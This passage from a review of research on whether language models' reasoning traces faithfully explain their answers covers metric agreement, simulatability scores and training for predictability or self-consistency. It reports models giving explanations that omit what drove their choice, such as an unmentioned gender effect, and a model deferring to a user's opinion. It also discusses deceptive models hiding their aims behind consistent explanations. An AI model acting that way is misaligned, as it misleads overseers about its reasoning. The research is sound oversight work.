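| Text-based | Unlearning, both question sets | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Text-based metrics and CC-SHAP, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Text-based metrics and CC-SHAP, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |

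Training on one text-based metric improved the others only somewhat more often than the roughly 50% of cases expected by chance. The links with the unlearning metric were stronger. Training on the filler tokens metric produced about 80% of the unlearning gain that came from training on unlearning directly, and training on unlearning improved early answering and filler tokens in every case the researchers counted.

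Scores on the adding-mistakes and paraphrasing metrics often moved in opposite directions. When the researchers trained on adding mistakes, paraphrasing scores fell in 8 of 12 cases. They suggest this is because only paraphrasing rewards a model for keeping its answer. A model that became more sensitive to every kind of edit would score better on the other three text-based metrics and worse on paraphrasing, even if its traces were no more accurate than before.

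The researchers also read the traces and found that the gains shared by several text-based metrics came mostly from traces that fitted their answers better. In one example, the model was asked how to improve health and chose a spa trip both before and after training. Before training, it wrote in its trace that a spa trip might not improve health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip involves rest, which is good for health. The second trace is more coherent, but it may be no better as an account of why the model chose the spa trip.

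Two metrics can therefore agree because both respond to coherence, length, difficulty or something else. Adding more metrics does not help if they all share the same fault. For instance, Angdembay and colleagues found that one signal agreed closely with step removal but not with the human labels. The FaithMATE researchers say they measured agreement and did not try to verify that any of the metrics is valid.

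Disagreement between metrics can be more informative than agreement. If two metrics meant to measure the same property regularly move in opposite directions, at least one of them must be measuring something else.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A better way to use a model's outputs is to check its explanations against its answers to related cases. If a model explains that it ruled out heart disease because of a patient's age, this suggests how it would respond to a patient of a different age. Researchers can give it that case and compare its response with the prediction, without having to judge whether the explanation looks faithful.

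Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way on 7,000 pairs of cases from datasets on health, business and ethics. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. A second model, the predictor, saw the first case and the answer to it, then predicted the answer to the second case. It did this once with the explanation and once without. The score, called normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the net share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

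NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with NSGs from 11% to 37%.

A predictor might succeed by using its own knowledge of the world instead of the explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises this problem for simulatability tests with people. Subtracting the predictor's accuracy without an explanation partly corrects for this, but any sensible explanation might help the predictor, even one unrelated to the model's reasoning.

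To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They also used only predictors from outside both families:

| Family of the model being predicted | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
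| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were more useful than other models' explanations in all five families, and the differences were statistically significant. This is evidence that a model's explanations can contain information about the model that an outsider can't work out from a single answer. But the other models' explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. Those models had no access to the reasoning they were explaining, so a high NSG by itself is weak evidence that an explanation describes the computation behind the answer.

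When an explanation improves predictions of a model's outputs, it contains information about how the model responds to similar inputs. That may be all a user needs. For example, someone checking a hiring model may care only whether it would make the same decision if the applicant's gender were different.

An explanation can correctly predict a model's answers without describing the method the model used. The digit-sum explanation would predict every answer about divisibility by 9, although the model gets those answers by dividing. Successful prediction also doesn't show that the explanation helped produce the answer. Mayne and colleagues set that question aside because they expect future models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

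A failed prediction can be stronger evidence. In one moral dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men, though its explanation had not mentioned gender. Between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, across the ten models for which the researchers report this figure.

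Some failures are due to chance, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable NSG was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models measured about 35%, so chance explains only a minority of the failures.

Predictions like these could provide a reference for other metrics. For example, researchers could check whether traces with high early-answering scores are more useful to predictors. This would not work for Simulatability, which is itself based on prediction. The labels for single traces would also be noisy, because each prediction is either right or wrong. A good overall average can also hide weak results on some datasets. The average NSG was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

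### Training models to be predictable

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turned this kind of test into a training method. In one version, the prompt contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A simulator model reads the prompt, the trace and the answer, then predicts what the model would have answered without the cue.

A trace becomes a positive example if the simulator's prediction is right and a negative example if it is wrong. The model rewrites each negative example to say openly that the cue influenced the answer, and the researchers keep the new version if it leads the simulator to the right prediction. Training then makes the positive examples more likely and the negative ones less likely.

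They scored the simulator with

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)),

where recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator identifies. A simulator that blamed the cue every time would have perfect recall but a G-mean of 0. With gpt-oss-120b on MMLU questions, training raised the G-mean by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the traces.

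The second version used related questions instead of cues, for example asking which item is least common rather than most common. The gains were only about 2 points, and on two of the four main datasets they came from more predictable answers rather than better traces.

The training also generalised unevenly. It worked on cues the model had not seen, but Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and related questions. With Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The models had learned more than a list of cues, but apparently not a general ability to report what influences them.

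In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat the last donut, which their husband had been saving, and adds that they think it wasn't. After training, the model first argues in its trace that it was unacceptable, then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answers no. The trace supports the correct prediction that the model would have answered yes without the user's opinion. But the model may not have settled on yes before deferring to the user, as the trace describes. Training rewarded traces that led to correct predictions, and a trace could do so while giving a false account of the model's steps.

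Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for self-consistency more generally. Some failures are hard to see in a single answer. For example, a model's tendency to agree with users may become clear only when someone compares its answers to users with different opinions. The paper proposes scoring groups of related prompts and answers with a function φ and training the model to raise the average score. In its simplest form, φ is 0 for a consistent group and −1 for an inconsistent one.

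For reasoning traces, researchers would change the factors described as decisive in the trace and check whether the trace explains any difference in the model's behaviour. Pres and colleagues argue that this kind of training is practical because checking outputs for consistency is easier than writing consistent ones. The check also often needs no outside source of correct answers.

They acknowledge that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming so cautious that its answers are useless, so they would combine this training with rewards for being helpful. They also accept that consistency "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty", since a deceptive model might learn to give explanations that fit its behaviour but hide its aims. They argue that such deception becomes harder to sustain as the range of tests grows.

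That is a reasonable reply when the deception concerns what the model would do, since researchers can test such claims. It doesn't help with an explanation like the digit sum, which is false but makes no false predictions. Training on φ also makes φ less useful as a test, because a high score may reflect practice at that kind of comparison. Researchers would need to test the model on kinds of influence that the training did not cover, as Hase and Potts did with cues against an answer.
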